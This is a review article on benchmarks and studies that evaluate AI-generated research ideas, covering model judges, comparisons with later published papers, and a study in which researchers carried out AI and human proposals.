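Claude Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE, with 60%. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, so thinking for longer helped, but no other model improved with more reasoning in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The other models scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues count as leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

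Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models' explanations still relied on the prompt in 42% of same-prompt comparisons. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and experts may therefore come from their using different criteria, which better instructions or training might fix.

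The contest was also uneven. The researchers talked to a colleague before settling their answers, while each model worked alone.

### Proposals that state what would refute them

Benchmarks with model judges differ in how much an idea must contain. LiveIdeaBench, by Ruan and colleagues, requires only a short idea based on a single keyword, and a panel of models scores the idea. Using a panel reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks, but not of a preference they all share. According to the comparison of benchmarks in *What Proves You Wrong*, Ruan and colleagues checked the panel against human ratings but did not require an idea to include an experiment or a measure of success. That leaves a judge with little information for scoring feasibility.

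Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach in Lit2Test, the benchmark they present in *What Proves You Wrong*. A model receives four related papers and must fill in six fields:

1. a gap in the literature
2. a hypothesis
3. the smallest experiment that could test it
4. the one measurement that would decide the matter
5. the result that would support the hypothesis
6. the result that would refute it

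In one set of papers on answering questions from long documents, one group of researchers reports that finding the relevant passages before reasoning about them reduces invented facts, while another reports that retrieving more text and giving it to a model that can read a lot at once is enough. The winning proposal would give both approaches the same amount of retrieved text, count unsupported claims as that amount grows, and state in advance which result would count against its hypothesis. The losing proposal did not specify such a result and went over its budget.

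Four models each wrote a proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, which gave 1,200 pairs of proposals to compare within the sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written none of the proposals, judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In 250 pairs, or about one in five, it changed its choice or called a tie at least once. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of the ranking and reported them separately. Based on the remaining 950, GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs, and a judge from another company produced the same ranking.

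The refuting result had almost no effect on this ranking. In a more detailed set of 180 judgments, the judge found a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and it was the sole deciding quality in one. All four models can evidently state a result that would refute their proposals. The differences in ranking came mostly from how small and practical the experiment was, and from the choice of measurement. Requiring a refuting result makes proposals easier to check, but Wang and colleagues also found that it did not improve them.

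The human evidence supporting the judge is limited. Three senior undergraduates in computer science compared 90 of the pairs, and their agreement on the winner was low (alpha of only 0.24). They had a clear majority on 39 of the 60 pairs on which the judge had been consistent, and 34 of those majorities agreed with the judge, which is 87% of the clear cases but 57% of the 60. The students' votes did rank the four models in the same order as the judge, so the evidence is again stronger for judging systems than for judging single ideas.

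### Twelve scores and a fixed budget

AlphaIdeaBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026, scores proposals on more qualities than these benchmarks and sets a budget. Half of its 100 tasks are calls for papers from machine learning workshops, and half are lists of open problems from surveys. Every proposal must fit within 200 hours on four A100 GPUs, $200 of paid model access, eight weeks and 40 hours of human labelling. The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gives 12 scores from 1 to 5:

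- Validity covers whether the proposal uses the literature correctly, defines a clear problem, has a method that addresses that problem, and makes a testable claim.
- Novelty has separate scores for the problem, the method, the scenario and the insight. A new scenario is a setting or constraint that forces a redesign, so switching to another dataset doesn't count.
- Feasibility covers the technical plan, the data, the budget, and whether the experiment could give a credible answer.

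Zhou and colleagues ran eight scaffolds, and also used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write the ideas. The table shows the average of the four scores in each group, and the overall score is the unweighted average of all 12.

| Scaffold | Validity | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoI-Agent | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.31 |
| SciMON | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 4.29 |
| AI-Researcher (Tang) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.18 |
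| VirSci | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.17 |
| ResearchAgent | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.12 |
| AI Scientist | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.05 |
| Agent Laboratory | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.04 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.02 |

The overall order only partly follows novelty, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as mainly a novelty ranking, since the other scores are close to the maximum. SciMON leads on novelty but comes second overall, and the AI Scientist-v2 is fourth on novelty but last overall because it loses points for testability and its technical plans. The near-perfect feasibility scores are also doubtful, because model judges matched experts poorly on feasibility in Ideation Arena.

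Four of these scaffolds also appear in Ideation Arena. SciMON comes first here, but experts in Ideation Arena ranked it last of the four when all four ran on DeepSeek V3.2. The other three keep the same order, with AI-Researcher ahead of VirSci and ResearchAgent. SciMON had no retrieval in Ideation Arena, and the judges and underlying models also differed, so it is unclear which difference changed its rank.

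When Zhou and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 mini as the judge, CoI-Agent still came first. But when they compared eight models inside the CoI-Agent scaffold, the top model depended on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked itself first and GPT-5 mini ranked GPT-5.4 mini first, so each judge's top choice came from its own company. Two cases don't prove a general bias, but they are a good reason to use more than one judge model for such comparisons.

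A scaffold's score on a single idea can also change a lot between runs. On a survey about models that use software tools, CoI-Agent first proposed treating simultaneous tool calls like database transactions, so that the system could undo them, and received 4 for scenario novelty. A rerun with the same budget produced a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, which received 2. Five of the other seven scaffolds had also proposed such defences. The judge scores each proposal separately, so it doesn't lower scores when several scaffolds propose much the same idea.

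A separate experiment varied the budget on three topics. For robot control, a larger budget moved the plan from simulation to 240 trials on a real robot. For tool use, it only added tests, and the plan called for 740 of the 2,000 available GPU hours. These hours are the proposals' estimates, which nobody checked by running the experiments.

### Checking the judge against peer reviews

Zhou and colleagues did more than most to validate their judge. They compared its novelty scores for 600 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences with the reviewers' comments. The reviewers had not scored these four kinds of novelty, so Gemini 3.7 Flash converted their comments into reference scores from 1 to 5. The same model then scored each paper from its title and abstract alone.

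Exact agreement is the share of papers for which the judge's score *ŷ* equals the reference score *y*, and agreement within one point is the share with |*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ 1. A third measure, DistAcc, is 1 − ½ Σ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|, where *p*ₖ is the share of papers with a judge's score of *k* and *q*ₖ is the share with a reference score of *k*.

| Kind of novelty | Within one point | Exact agreement | Papers per conference |
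|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 94–97% | 53–58% | 74–114 |
| Method | 96–97% | 43–49% | 190–194 |
| Scenario | 81–88% | 36–39% | 31–56 |
| Insight | 75–91% | 35–50% | 80–111 |

Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, especially when scores cluster in the middle. For problem and method novelty, the average scores from the judge and the reference were between 2.65 and 3.14. A judge that gave every idea a 3 without reading it would be within one point of every reference score except 1 and 5. It would therefore match the real judge's rate of agreement within one point if 1s and 5s made up about 3–6% of the reference scores. That is plausible, because the rubric describes 3 as typical of a solid conference paper and reserves 5 for ideas that found a new field or paradigm. The rate of exact agreement for a judge that always gave a 3 would equal the share of 3s in the reference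 scores.

The paper doesn't give the share of each reference score, so the result for this judge is unknown. Two invented distributions, both with an average of 3, show how much depends on it:

| Shares of scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | "Always 3" within one point | "Always 3" exact |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 22%, 52%, 22%, 2% | 96% | 52% |
| 15%, 20%, 30%, 20%, 15% | 70% | 30% |

If the real scores resemble the first row, the judge did about as well as one that read none of the papers, but if they resemble the second, it did very well. Zhou and colleagues say they are releasing the reference scores, so other researchers should be able to check which row is closer.

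The judge's DistAcc for problem novelty was 91–94%, which is higher than it would have been if the judge had always answered 3. For a judge that always answers 3, DistAcc is also the share of 3s. The published figures imply that this share is at most about 83%, because with more 3s the real judge's exact agreement would have been higher than it was. But DistAcc ignores which paper gets which score, so a judge could shuffle its scores among the papers at random and keep the same result.

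Another weakness is that Gemini scores both the reviews and the abstracts. If it tends to answer 3 when either is vague, the two scores will agree for reasons unrelated to novelty. There is some evidence against this. On the NeurIPS and ICML papers, judges from DeepSeek and OpenAI came within one point of Gemini's reference scores for problem and method novelty 91–99% of the time, about as often as Gemini itself. However, this would also happen if nearly all the scores were 2, 3 or 4. On the ICLR papers, the other judges did worse, at 82–89%, but they were apparently compared with different reference scores, since the average for method novelty was 3.11 for them and 2.65 for Gemini.

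The validation is weakest for scenario novelty, where the judge scored papers 0.27 to 0.58 points lower than the reference on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all eight scaffolds rarely change the setting of a problem, with average scores from 1.25 to 1.87. Raising those scores by half a point would still leave them below the scores for other kinds of novelty, so the conclusion probably holds. The eight scores for validity and feasibility have no human reference.

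### What a reader can settle from the text

Model judges are quite good at detecting missing or faulty parts of a proposal. Wang and colleagues put an obvious fault into one field of each of 20 proposals, such as the measurement or the result that would refute the idea. The judge preferred the original every time, whichever version came first. When the fault was subtle, it still preferred the original more often than not, and harmless rewording made no difference. In AlphaIdeaBench, a draft that broke off where its method should have begun received 2 out of 5 for its technical plan. But judges don't always penalize an empty field. The released record of CoI-Agent's idea about simultaneous tool calls has an empty method field, yet the judge gave it 4 for method novelty and 5 for technical feasibility. The method may have been described in another field.

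Readers can also spot a plan that plainly needs too much computing time. One protein design proposal would have used many possible shapes of each molecule instead of one, and the AlphaIdeaBench judge gave it a 2 for budget feasibility because the work would take more than 200 GPU hours.

Judging novelty requires searching for earlier work, but the experts in Ideation Arena relied on the supplied abstracts and their own knowledge. In the recorded discussions for TASTE, 9% of disagreements arose because one researcher didn't know about a relevant earlier paper. Another 17% came from misreading a proposal, and 6% from text that confused both readers. More time and clearer writing would resolve many of these disagreements.

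Other disagreements would remain. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of making progress differently. In 23%, the largest identified group, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Careful experts can disagree about such things even when they read the proposal correctly, and only an experiment can settle the disagreement.

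## Ideas compared with the papers researchers went on to publish

Benchmarks that score a model's idea by its closeness to a target paper usually give the model only literature that predates the paper. Nobody carries out the model's idea. The published results come from testing the paper's idea, so they count as evidence for the model's idea only if the two are the same.

Small differences between a proposal and a published paper can matter. For example, a lenient judge might match Chain-of-Verification with a proposal that lets the model see its draft while it answers the checking questions, but the published results would be poor evidence that the proposal works.

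### Recovering the idea in one paper

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Idea Bench 2025*, built their benchmark from 3,495 AI conference papers. Each item goes through the same steps:

1. A model, DeepSeek V3, picks out ten highly cited works from the target paper's references, and two researchers choose five of them as the paper's inspirations.
2. A program summarises the target's topic, motivation and experimental plan, leaving out the name of the method.
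3. The idea generator receives the topic and a summary of the five inspirations, and writes several ideas.
4. DeepSeek V3 scores each idea from 0 to 5 for closeness to the target, and the best score counts.
5. DeepSeek V3 also compares each idea with the target and three other papers, and picks the closest. The generator passes if the judge picks the target for at least one idea.

Qiu and colleagues tested four generators, all of which stayed on topic, with scores of 4.97 or higher. Their ideas matched the target paper's motivation (2.4 to 3.6) and experimental plan (2.0 to 2.7) much less closely. The generators passed the multiple-choice test on motivation 51–61% of the time, but this is hard to interpret because each gets several tries, and three ideas would pass 58% of the time if the judge picked papers at random. The benchmark's separate feasibility score depends on how often researchers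 cite papers about an idea's ingredients, so ideas with popular ingredients score higher whether or not those ingredients would work together.

*IdeaBench*, by Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues (2025), covers 2,374 biomedical papers and the 29,408 papers they cite. For each biomedical paper, a model reads the abstracts of its references and generates research ideas, which the benchmark ranks against the paper's own. Qiu and colleagues object that titles and abstracts often leave out the motivation and the experimental steps.

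Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, divided the task into finding inspirations, combining them into a hypothesis, and ranking hypotheses. The benchmark uses 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. One example is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which combines multi-layer logistic regression (the background) with the chain rule from calculus (the inspiration).

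In the first task, a model receives a research question and 75 papers, two or three of which are real inspirations, and picks three. GPT-4o found 45.7% of the real inspirations, while random choice would find 4%. About two thirds of the papers are easy to rule out because they come from other disciplines or have no close connection to the question, but a model that ruled those out and then guessed would still find only about 11%.

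Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave seven recent models a paper's whole bibliography, excluding anything published on or after the paper's date. For each of 643 papers in machine learning and five other sciences, each model wrote five hypotheses, and other models judged whether each matched the paper's idea. Between 3.4% and 15.0% did, depending on the model and the field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, at 13.3%.

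The average rose to 36.0% when the four best models reviewed one another's hypotheses and a tournament picked the winners without access to the target paper. That is 2.4 times the best comparable rate for a single model. The combined system chose its five hypotheses from 20, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates.

### How much help a model needs

A paper's bibliography is a strong hint about its main idea, because researchers compile it around an idea they have settled on. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an even stronger hint. It provides a model with two "parent" papers and tests whether it can predict the main insight of a paper that builds on both, so the model doesn't have to find the right pair itself.

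*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much information such help contains, using a method that resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model asks a question, lists possible answers and gives each a probability. A second model, the guide, is given the target idea and picks an answer from the list. An answer to which the first model gave probability *p* counts as −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely answers count as more bits. The game ends when a judge accepts the first model's idea as essentially the same as the target.

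In a simplified example, the target is ResNet, a neural network design from computer vision. The model gives a probability of 0.30 to computer vision as the field, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits. Three answers, totaling 7.38 bits, lead it to the idea. If the model chose its own answers at random, using its stated probabilities, it would follow the same path with probability 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 167. In general, if the answers total *K* bits, the model would reach the idea without help with probability at least 2^−*K*.

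The target in one real run was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents:

| Bits spent so far | What the model had worked out |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field is memory and knowledge for language agents |
| 32.8 | The idea is a library of reusable skills |
| 48.2 | Agents share the library, and a language model checks new skills |
| 62.0 | An ontology records how the skills relate to one another |
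| 64.1 | The judge accepts the idea |

The judge accepted the idea even though it didn't mention that SkillNet creates some of its skills from GitHub repositories, because an idea only has to describe the central object and how it works.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular deep learning papers from May to September 2026. The median amount of help it took to reach a paper's idea was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight GLM 5.3. At 69.9 bits, the chance of reaching that particular idea without help is at least about 9 × 10⁻²². The true chance could be higher, and the model could also have many other good ideas.

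In its successful runs, Opus 5 needed an average of 72 bits of help. About 15 bits went to finding the field and the type of contribution. Most of the help, about 44 bits, went to finding keywords for the idea's specific concepts, and some of those bits were for hints about the first two letters of a missing term.

### Comparing many ideas with a whole field

A model's ideas might miss one target paper and still anticipate other work in the field. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models' ideas with all the later papers they could find in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. Agents running on six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, using only literature available by the end of 2025. The researchers then collected 11,566 papers from January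 to August 2026 for the comparison.

A judge compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals on contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The paper's score is the weighted share of these fields on which at least one proposal matches it. Each field has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that field, so rarer matches count for more.

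Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another to measure how much researchers in the same field agree. The proposals reached 18% of this human level on ideas and 26% on a similar measure of which papers they cite. The human level is only 10.5–13.9%, so most of what researchers publish has no close counterpart among the other papers either.

The proposals compared with ReMoE, one of the 2026 papers, illustrate what counts as a match. Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them to use. Loading an expert that isn't already in fast memory takes time, so ReMoE retrains the router to select recently used experts more often. One proposal would also train the router to reuse experts. Another would leave the model unchanged, predict which experts a prompt will need, and load them early. The judge matched both proposals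 to ReMoE on problem and motivation, but only the first on approach and plan. Both proposals are plausible, and comparing them with ReMoE can't show which would be faster.

The table gives the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that were matched on each field when the agents had an assigned topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
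| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Vague wording may partly explain this, because a vague proposal can match many papers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They had models forecast five ideas at a time for 52 machine learning topics and checked the forecasts against papers from roughly the next three months. With the same prompting strategy, at least one forecast came true in 94.9% of trials for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and 75.6% for GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the outcomes, rated the forecasts from Qwen2.5 models as broader. Li and colleagues do not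 know how much of the lead this breadth explains, because the lead persisted under a stricter matching rule for several prompting strategies.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that models and researchers have in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier works behind each paper's idea. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed their own ideas. Another model labelled each idea's motivation and method, using seven categories for each.

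The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the published ideas and 47.1–64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the published ideas and 22.5–38.7% of the models' ideas. Only the models were prompted to look for gaps across the supplied papers. This may have contributed to the difference, because connecting the papers is an easy way to fill such a gap.

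### Novelty ratings in hindsight

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later papers to check a model judge's ratings. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas, half with retrieved papers from before June 2023 and half from a topic name alone. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and counted a paper as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96.

Each matching paper has an impact of 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*, where *c* is its citation count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

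The judge rated the two sets of ideas almost equally overall, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. The average hindsight score was 0.297 for the ideas based on retrieved papers and 0.119 for the others. Among the retrieval-based ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower hindsight scores (correlation −0.29). For the other ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which was not statistically significant. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

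The negative correlation could also come from the scoring method. Few papers in any collection closely resemble an unusual idea, so such an idea tends to score low whether or not it is good. The score also depends heavily on where the matching paper appeared. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403, which most likely means its best match was at a leading conference but had very few citations compared with the most cited paper.

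Other evidence against relying on judges doesn't depend on publication. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had models make claims about two machine learning benchmarks for which every result is already known. When they optimised an idea-generating system for a judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. They tested only one such system.

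### Good ideas that nobody pursued

An idea without a matching paper may be bad, or researchers may not have tried it yet. Jiang acknowledges that comparing ideas with later papers favours conformity, but accepts this in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research. A model could also learn this preference in training. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement with later papers as the training target and as a proxy for a proposal's quality.

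Zhong and colleagues reply that their benchmark describes what researchers chose to do, and that a low score doesn't by itself mean an idea is bad. They also had 11 reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other group's literature. The scores below are out of 100.

| | Papers with a match | Proposals with a match | Papers without a match | Proposals without a match |
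|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50 | 39 | 49 | 38 |
| Feasibility | 74 | 66 | 76 | 61 |
| Expected success | 69 | 54 | 72 | 47 |

Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often, and Zhong and colleagues infer that these are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But unmatched papers scored slightly higher on expected success than matched ones, so having no match isn't in itself a sign of weakness. Reviewers also suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of the proposals and 39% of their reviews of the papers, which may have influenced their scores. Given the reviews, the unmatched proposals are unlikely to be good ideas on the whole, but expected success is a forecast from the text, and someone would have to carry them out to find out how many would work.

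### Failures that nobody published

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures. If a group tries an idea, finds that it makes results worse and doesn't publish, a model that proposes the same idea gets no credit, just as if nobody had tried it. These benchmarks therefore can't estimate how often a model's ideas would fail. They can also give credit to bad ideas. If several groups try a method and only the one with a lucky result publishes, a model that proposes the method gets full credit even though it usually fails.

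Li and colleagues concede that publication is a delayed and incomplete record, and claim to measure only what a community takes up. Zhong and colleagues answer a related objection, that many of the 2026 papers are unreviewed preprints. They argue that even a weak paper records a direction its authors thought worth pursuing and releasing. This is a reasonable defence of a benchmark about researchers' choices, but the benchmark still misses many failures because researchers choose not to release them.

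Wen, Ma and Liang say that *Priced Guidance* doesn't test whether a model can identify which ideas work, and they leave that to future research. A more direct test is to ask a model to predict which of two published methods scored higher.

### Memory that looks like foresight

Researchers usually guard against contamination by choosing papers from after a model's training data ends, but this stops working as new models appear. Qiu and colleagues used papers from after early October 2023 because that was when GPT-4o's training data ended, and Liu and colleagues used papers from 2024. Current models have trained on later data. Liu and colleagues point out that they can replace old papers with new ones because their extraction process is automatic.

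The dates in Jiang's study offer less protection against the model having already seen the papers. Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period the scored papers cover. Jiang calls this a safety margin, but the model could have seen any paper from those months. One successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023.

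Later studies checked for memory more directly:

- Chen, Fei and colleagues looked separately at 236 papers that became public after the training knowledge of all seven models ended. Their combined system matched 31.1% of the time on these papers, compared with 36.0% on the full set.
- Wen, Ma and Liang excluded any paper that one of their models could recall from its title. The cost of reaching an idea showed no significant link with the paper's date, although memory should have made the earlier papers cheaper.
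- Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026. These reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models, which may have seen some of the papers, reached 14%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out some benefit from memory.

Memorization is also unlikely to explain the gap that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found. A model that had memorized the published ideas would generate more ideas like them, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

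## Ideas carried out by human researchers

When no published work matches a model's idea, someone has to try the idea to find out whether it works. In 2025, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study, in which reviewers had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. They then compared each idea's scores before and after execution.

### How the study worked

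The 43 executors came from 31 institutions. Each received one idea at random, which gave 24 projects based on AI ideas and 19 based on human ideas. If the executors had chosen which ideas to carry out, the strongest researchers might have taken the most promising ones, and the results would have reflected their skill as well as the ideas. Random assignment removes that bias on average, but it can't separate the executor's skill from the quality of the idea in any single project, because only one person carried out each idea.

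The executors each spent about 100 hours on their projects and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiment, such as the datasets or the wording of a prompt, but not the proposed method. They could also develop the project further and publish it under their own names if they disclosed the idea's source, which gave them a reason to do the work well.

Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, about four per project, without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea. They scored novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Two further scores served as controls:

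- Code quality, from 1 to 5, covers whether the code is complete and whether someone else could reproduce the experiments with it. A low score would suggest that the executor had done the work badly.
- Faithfulness, from 1 to 10, covers how closely the paper follows the original plan. A 6 means that the core idea is intact but some details have changed noticeably. A low score would mean that the reviewers had judged a different idea.

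The review form showed the original plan only after the reviewer had given the overall score, so the plan's promises were less likely to influence that score.

One of the human ideas was to make a language model respond as if it lacked dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model checks whether a question involves the forbidden topic, others answer or deflect it, and another reviews the reply. The executor built this system and added a program that tested different prompts automatically. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the accuracy of a small Llama model fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

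Reviewers gave this project an average overall score of 5.3, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference and 6 is just above it. This was the highest score among eight projects that Si and colleagues picked at random to publish in full. The other two human ideas scored 3.0 and 4.0, and the five AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0.

### What happened to the scores

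The average overall score of the AI ideas that people carried out fell from 5.38 as proposals to 3.41 after execution, while the average for the human ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The ideation-execution gap was therefore about −1.97 for AI ideas and −0.63 for human ideas, a difference of 1.35 points before rounding.

The scores of AI ideas also fell significantly more than those of human ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The table gives the changes for all 19 human ideas and 18 of the 24 AI ideas. This is the stricter comparison because it excludes six AI ideas that had lost an important part of their planned experiment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scores of both kinds of idea fell equally, corrected for testing several measures.

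| Measure | Change for human ideas | Change for AI ideas | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.11 | 1.10 | 0.021 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.84 | 1.92 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.92 | 1.87 | 0.004 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −2.01 | 1.38 | 0.006 |

The effectiveness scores are the most informative because they allow a forecast to be checked against a result. On average, the forecasts were about right for human ideas but almost two points too high for AI ideas. Two points on this scale separate a method that beats the baselines in some settings from one that beats them clearly and consistently.

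The overall score of the human ideas fell even though their other three scores barely changed. Reviewers of the finished projects may have applied a higher standard, since the form asked them to judge each one as a short conference paper. They could also see faults in the experiments that were not visible in the proposals. Neither kind of idea scored well in absolute terms, because a 3 on this scale is a clear rejection and a 4 is a rejection.

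### Which of the differences are significant

After execution, the human ideas led by 0.56 points overall. This lead is not statistically significant when each of the 43 ideas counts once. It appears significant only when each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation.

Counting ideas rather than reviews is the better method here. If a project has a disappointing result, all four of its reviewers see that result, so their low scores are not four independent pieces of evidence about AI ideas. More reviews of the same 43 projects would make each project's score more precise, but they wouldn't show how other ideas would have fared.

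By a rough calculation, the lead of 0.56 would be significant if each review counts once, but not if each idea does. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the overall scores of individual ideas had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.16 for human ideas and 1.34 for AI ideas. Single reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the scores after execution were spread out in the same way, the lead would have a standard error of about 0.38 when counting ideas and 0.27 when counting reviews. A difference usually counts as significant when it is at least two standard errors from zero, and this one would be 1.5 away by the first method and 2.1 by the second.

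The difference between the falls in score is larger because it adds the AI ideas' 0.78-point lead as proposals to the human ideas' 0.56-point lead as finished projects. The total is 1.35 after allowing for rounding. On the same assumptions, its standard error is about 0.54, so the difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero even when each idea is counted only once.

The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant mainly because it is large. Comparing each idea's earlier and later scores often makes a test more sensitive by cancelling out the idea's general quality, but it helped little here because the two scores were almost unrelated. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI proposals by more than the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better once carried out.

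### Changes to the experiments

A score could fall because the executor tested something different from what the reviewers had read. Si and colleagues counted 56 changes to the human ideas and 74 to the AI ideas, about three per idea in both groups. All the changes were to the experiment, not the method.

The types of change differed more between AI and human ideas than the total number of changes did. Executors changed or added datasets 18 times for AI ideas and 11 times for human ideas, and changed metrics 13 times for AI ideas and 5 times for human ideas. They had to fill in missing prompts 7 times for AI ideas and 13 times for human ideas. Some of the changes to AI ideas corrected mistakes. One proposal called for a set of ethical dilemmas that doesn't exist, and another, on reducing social bias, called for measuring factual accuracy.

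Many of the changes improved the experiment. One AI proposal, on parsing informal language, had no prompting baselines for the main task, so the executor added some. Stronger baselines make it harder for a method to look good, but they expose weaknesses the method already had.

Six AI proposals called for experts or native speakers to rate large numbers of outputs, but the executors used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, planned to ask native speakers and cultural experts whether a model's answers suited different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal singled out the work with native speakers as a potentially major contribution. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

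Replacing expert judges with models can reverse a result. In one of the projects that Li and Chen traced, researchers built a simulated patient for trainee therapists to practise with. Experts found it more faithful to real patients than plain GPT-4, while model judges preferred plain GPT-4.

Even so, the lost evaluations can't explain much of the gap. The overall score of AI ideas fell by an average of 1.97 points across all 24 ideas, and by 2.01 points without the six. The scores of those six must therefore have fallen by about 1.9 points on average, slightly less than the others. But the model had proposed more work in those six than the available time allowed, and the reviewers of the proposals had rewarded this.

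### Reviewers who assumed success

Si and colleagues also sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject. Reviewers of the proposals wrote mostly about the idea itself and rarely about details of the experiment. Many gave scores on the assumption that the method would work. One said so about Conceptual Pivot Prompting, a way of reducing social bias by having the model reason through analogies. The reviewer thought it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they did not. The project's average score after the experiments were carried out was 4.0.

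Almost all reviewers of the finished projects discussed the results. One reviewer gave a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks a low overall score because it did little better than prompting the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed weak baselines, missing analyses, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements. Some of these problems were visible in the written plans, but reading about an actual experiment seems to have drawn attention to them.

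This explains why scores fall in general, but it doesn't fully explain why they fall further for AI ideas, since reviewers read the human proposals the same way. The assumption of success must have raised the scores of AI ideas more than those of human ideas. That would happen if the AI proposals promised larger advances, or if their methods failed more often.

The agent chose its ideas from many drafts by judging only the text, which could produce both effects. Selecting from a large pool this way favours ideas that read better than they are, and if the same qualities appeal to the human reviewers, they will overrate those ideas too. A system that selected ideas by running quick experiments might not have this problem.

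The AI proposals may also have benefited from being longer. They averaged about 1,180 words in the 2024 study, compared with 902 for the human ones, and the experts in Ideation Arena tended to prefer the longer of two proposals. After execution, every idea had a paper of the same length, so any such advantage would have disappeared.

Li and Chen provide similar evidence from a small study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that saw only the final texts preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some of them may have been better ideas.

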